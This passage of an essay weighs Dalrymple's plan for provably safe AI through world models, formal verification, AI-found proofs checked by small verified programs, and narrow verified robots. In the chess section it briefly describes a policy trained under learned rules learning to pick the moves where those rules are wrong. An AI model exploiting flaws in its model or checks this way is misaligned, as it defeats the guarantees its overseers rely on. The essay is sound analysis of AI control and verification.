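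Assuming the worst doesn't help, because the verifier must then reject every program that the model can't distinguish from one with an exploit. The latent safety filters likewise had to block every situation that the encoder couldn't distinguish from a dangerous one.

The sceptic also doubted, with less confidence, that anyone could check proofs about such a model. A detailed simulation of the world might take too much computation to run on many inputs, and proving something about all inputs is usually harder than running a few. Even simulation alone would be slow. If one run takes a day on one machine, estimating one policy's failure probability to within 0.01 takes 72,500 runs, or about 72 days on a thousand machines.

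A defender of the framework replied that the model only has to predict the variables in the specification, for the outputs the AI system may produce. The sceptic answered that those variables can depend on anything else in the world, so predicting them may be as hard as predicting everything. The defender countered that engineers prove a bridge survives an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate, and cryptographers prove protocols secure, given some assumptions, without modelling the people who use them. Similarly, a proof that an AI system never communicates outside a trusted channel may not need a very detailed model.

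These examples work because they replace a large part of the world with an assumption. The bridge proof treats the earthquake as an input of limited size, so it needs no variables for the state of the Earth's crust. The sceptic accepted such cases and asked for interesting ones that ordinary tools can't already handle. The defender suggested using a detailed computer model of the human body to prove whether a chemical is harmful to swallow.

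Checking a proposed drug against a world model differs from certifying a policy because the model would be used to test one chemical at a time. For a single chemical, simulation works with any number of state variables, as long as the model runs fast enough and someone can specify a distribution of patients. An AI system that designs drugs could therefore be useful without anyone proving anything about the network inside it, because each drug gets its own test. The same approach doesn't work for a system that acts continuously and reaches new states before anyone can check them.

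### The chess example

The same defender argued that learning an environment is much easier than learning to act well in it. For example, a network can learn the rules of chess far more easily than it can learn to win. Developers could estimate how often the learned rules are wrong, then formally verify that a chess program cannot lose within n moves under those rules. Testing the program against human players gives a weaker guarantee, because the players may not think of a strategy that beats it.

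Counting rows and policies supports the defender of verification against a world model. A finite model with S states and A actions has S × A rows of transition probabilities, but Aˢ policies that pick one fixed action in each state. With 20 states and three actions, that is 60 rows and about 3.5 billion policies. Dynamic programming works from the rows and finds the best or worst policy without listing them all.

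But chess also shows that a short model doesn't guarantee an easy proof. The rules fit on a few pages, but the number of possible positions is enormous. The program's own moves are fixed, but the verifier has to consider every reply by the opponent, who typically has about 35 legal moves. That makes about 53 million lines of play for five replies, 3 × 10¹⁵ for ten, and 8 × 10³⁰ for twenty. Many lines lead to the same positions, which reduces the work, but not enough to make long games easy. Even with a tiny, perfect world model, the proof is out of reach for large n unless someone finds an argument that covers many positions at once.

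Errors in the learned rules are a separate problem. If the rules are wrong for one in 10,000 combinations of position and move, 40 randomly chosen moves run into an error only 0.4% of the time, but a program trained to win under those rules may learn to choose the moves where they are wrong. The defender acknowledged this and proposed comparing the model's predictions with what happens during play and switching the program off at the first contradiction. In chess, the contradiction shows up on the board, usually before the game is lost, but with the worn brakes the first contradiction is the crash itself, so the check comes too late to prevent it.

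### Proofs found by AI and checked by small programs

Dalrymple's main answer to the problem of scale is that AI systems could search for the proofs. He points to algorithms such as SMT solvers and branch-and-bound, which repeatedly splits a problem and discards the parts it can settle. These algorithms run faster with good guesses about what to try next, but bad guesses don't make their results wrong, only slower, so an untrusted AI could supply the guesses. Dalrymple also argues that an AI in this role has almost no way to gain influence in the world, since it can only make a calculation finish sooner.

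A small program that people have verified separately would check the certificate. Dalrymple expects certificates to combine several kinds of argument, including the reach-avoid supermartingales that Žikelić and colleagues trained as neural networks.

A good idea can make a proof much shorter. Suppose a program has 100 on/off switches, all off at the start, and always flips exactly two at a time. An alarm sounds only if an odd number are on. The program has about 10³⁰ states, but flipping two switches changes the number that are on by two or not at all, so the number stays even and the alarm never sounds. To express this as a barrier function, let B be 1 if the number is odd and 0 if it is even. Then η and c are both zero, so the failure probability is zero whatever policy chooses the switches and however long the program runs. An AI system that is good at mathematics would be well suited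 to searching for such functions.

Other programs have no known shortcut. For the alarm built from a logical formula, one setting of the switches that makes the formula true is enough to prove that the alarm can sound. Proving that it can never sound requires showing that no setting makes the formula true. Most complexity theorists believe that no proof system has short proofs for all such formulas. If the shortest proof for some formula had 2¹⁰⁰ steps, a checker that handles 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 40,000 years, however quickly an AI system found the proof. Some advocates cite Gödel's completeness theorem, which ensures that every consequence of a set of axioms has a formal proof but doesn't limit the proof's length.

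A neural certificate may be longer than it looks, because the proof that it meets its conditions everywhere can be a long list of cells. AI would help most by replacing that list with a general argument, like the one for the ring of rooms.

Skill at proving theorems is only indirect evidence that similar proofs can be found for neural networks. The statement of a typical theorem fits on a page, and mathematicians choose problems partly because they hope for a readable proof. A safety claim about a policy inside a model like Cosmos 3 must include the model's 16 billion trained weights, and there is no obvious reason that training would produce weights that allow a simple proof.

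Dalrymple has evidence that proofs about large networks are possible. Participants in a competition for neural network verification formally proved that some predictions of VGG16, an image classifier with more than 100 million weights, are robust to small changes in the image. The proofs required access to the weights but no understanding of how the network fails. The result is impressive because the input has about 150,000 numbers. But such a proof usually covers only small changes to one image and a single evaluation of the network, whereas a policy acts thousands of times and each action changes the next input.

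The plan has another advantage despite the worst-case theorems, which is that developers don't have to certify an arbitrary network. They can choose a policy because it has a short proof, as Kong and colleagues do when they train a controller together with its certificate. Dalrymple also expects the final policy to be a much smaller network than the system that found it. It is still unknown how much ability a general AI system would have to lose to be provable.

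### Narrower tasks

One fallback is to verify systems for particular jobs instead of general AI. Dalrymple's example is a robot that installs solar panels without harming animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and that talks to people only through a highly structured script. Dalrymple thinks people could specify this task without causing paralysis. A commenter on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* thought even a provably safe robot factory was implausible under the plan, and considered it close to the minimum such a project would have to deliver.

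Existing methods can verify part of the solar-panel task, because the designers can choose a safety rule with very few variables. Suppose the robot moves at up to 0.5 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 1 m/s². It then stops within 0.7 seconds and travels at most 0.225 metres. In that time, an animal that moves at up to 1 m/s covers at most 0.7 metres. If the robot always stops when an animal comes within 0.925 metres, it will have stopped before they can touch. This proof involves only a distance and a speed, and it holds for any neural network that plans the work, as long as the rule can override it.

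The difficulty then lies in the sensors. If the detector misses one approaching animal in a thousand, and ten approach each day, the robot fails to stop about once in 100 days. Verifying the robot's motion does not reduce this failure rate. The rule about existing structures is harder to verify because the model must include how a roof bears loads and how drilling affects it, and both differ from house to house.

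Dalrymple acknowledges that tasks like this would be valuable and ambitious but would not end the period of acute risk from AI, as the larger plan was meant to. A verified installation robot does not reduce the risk from an unverified general system that someone else has built.
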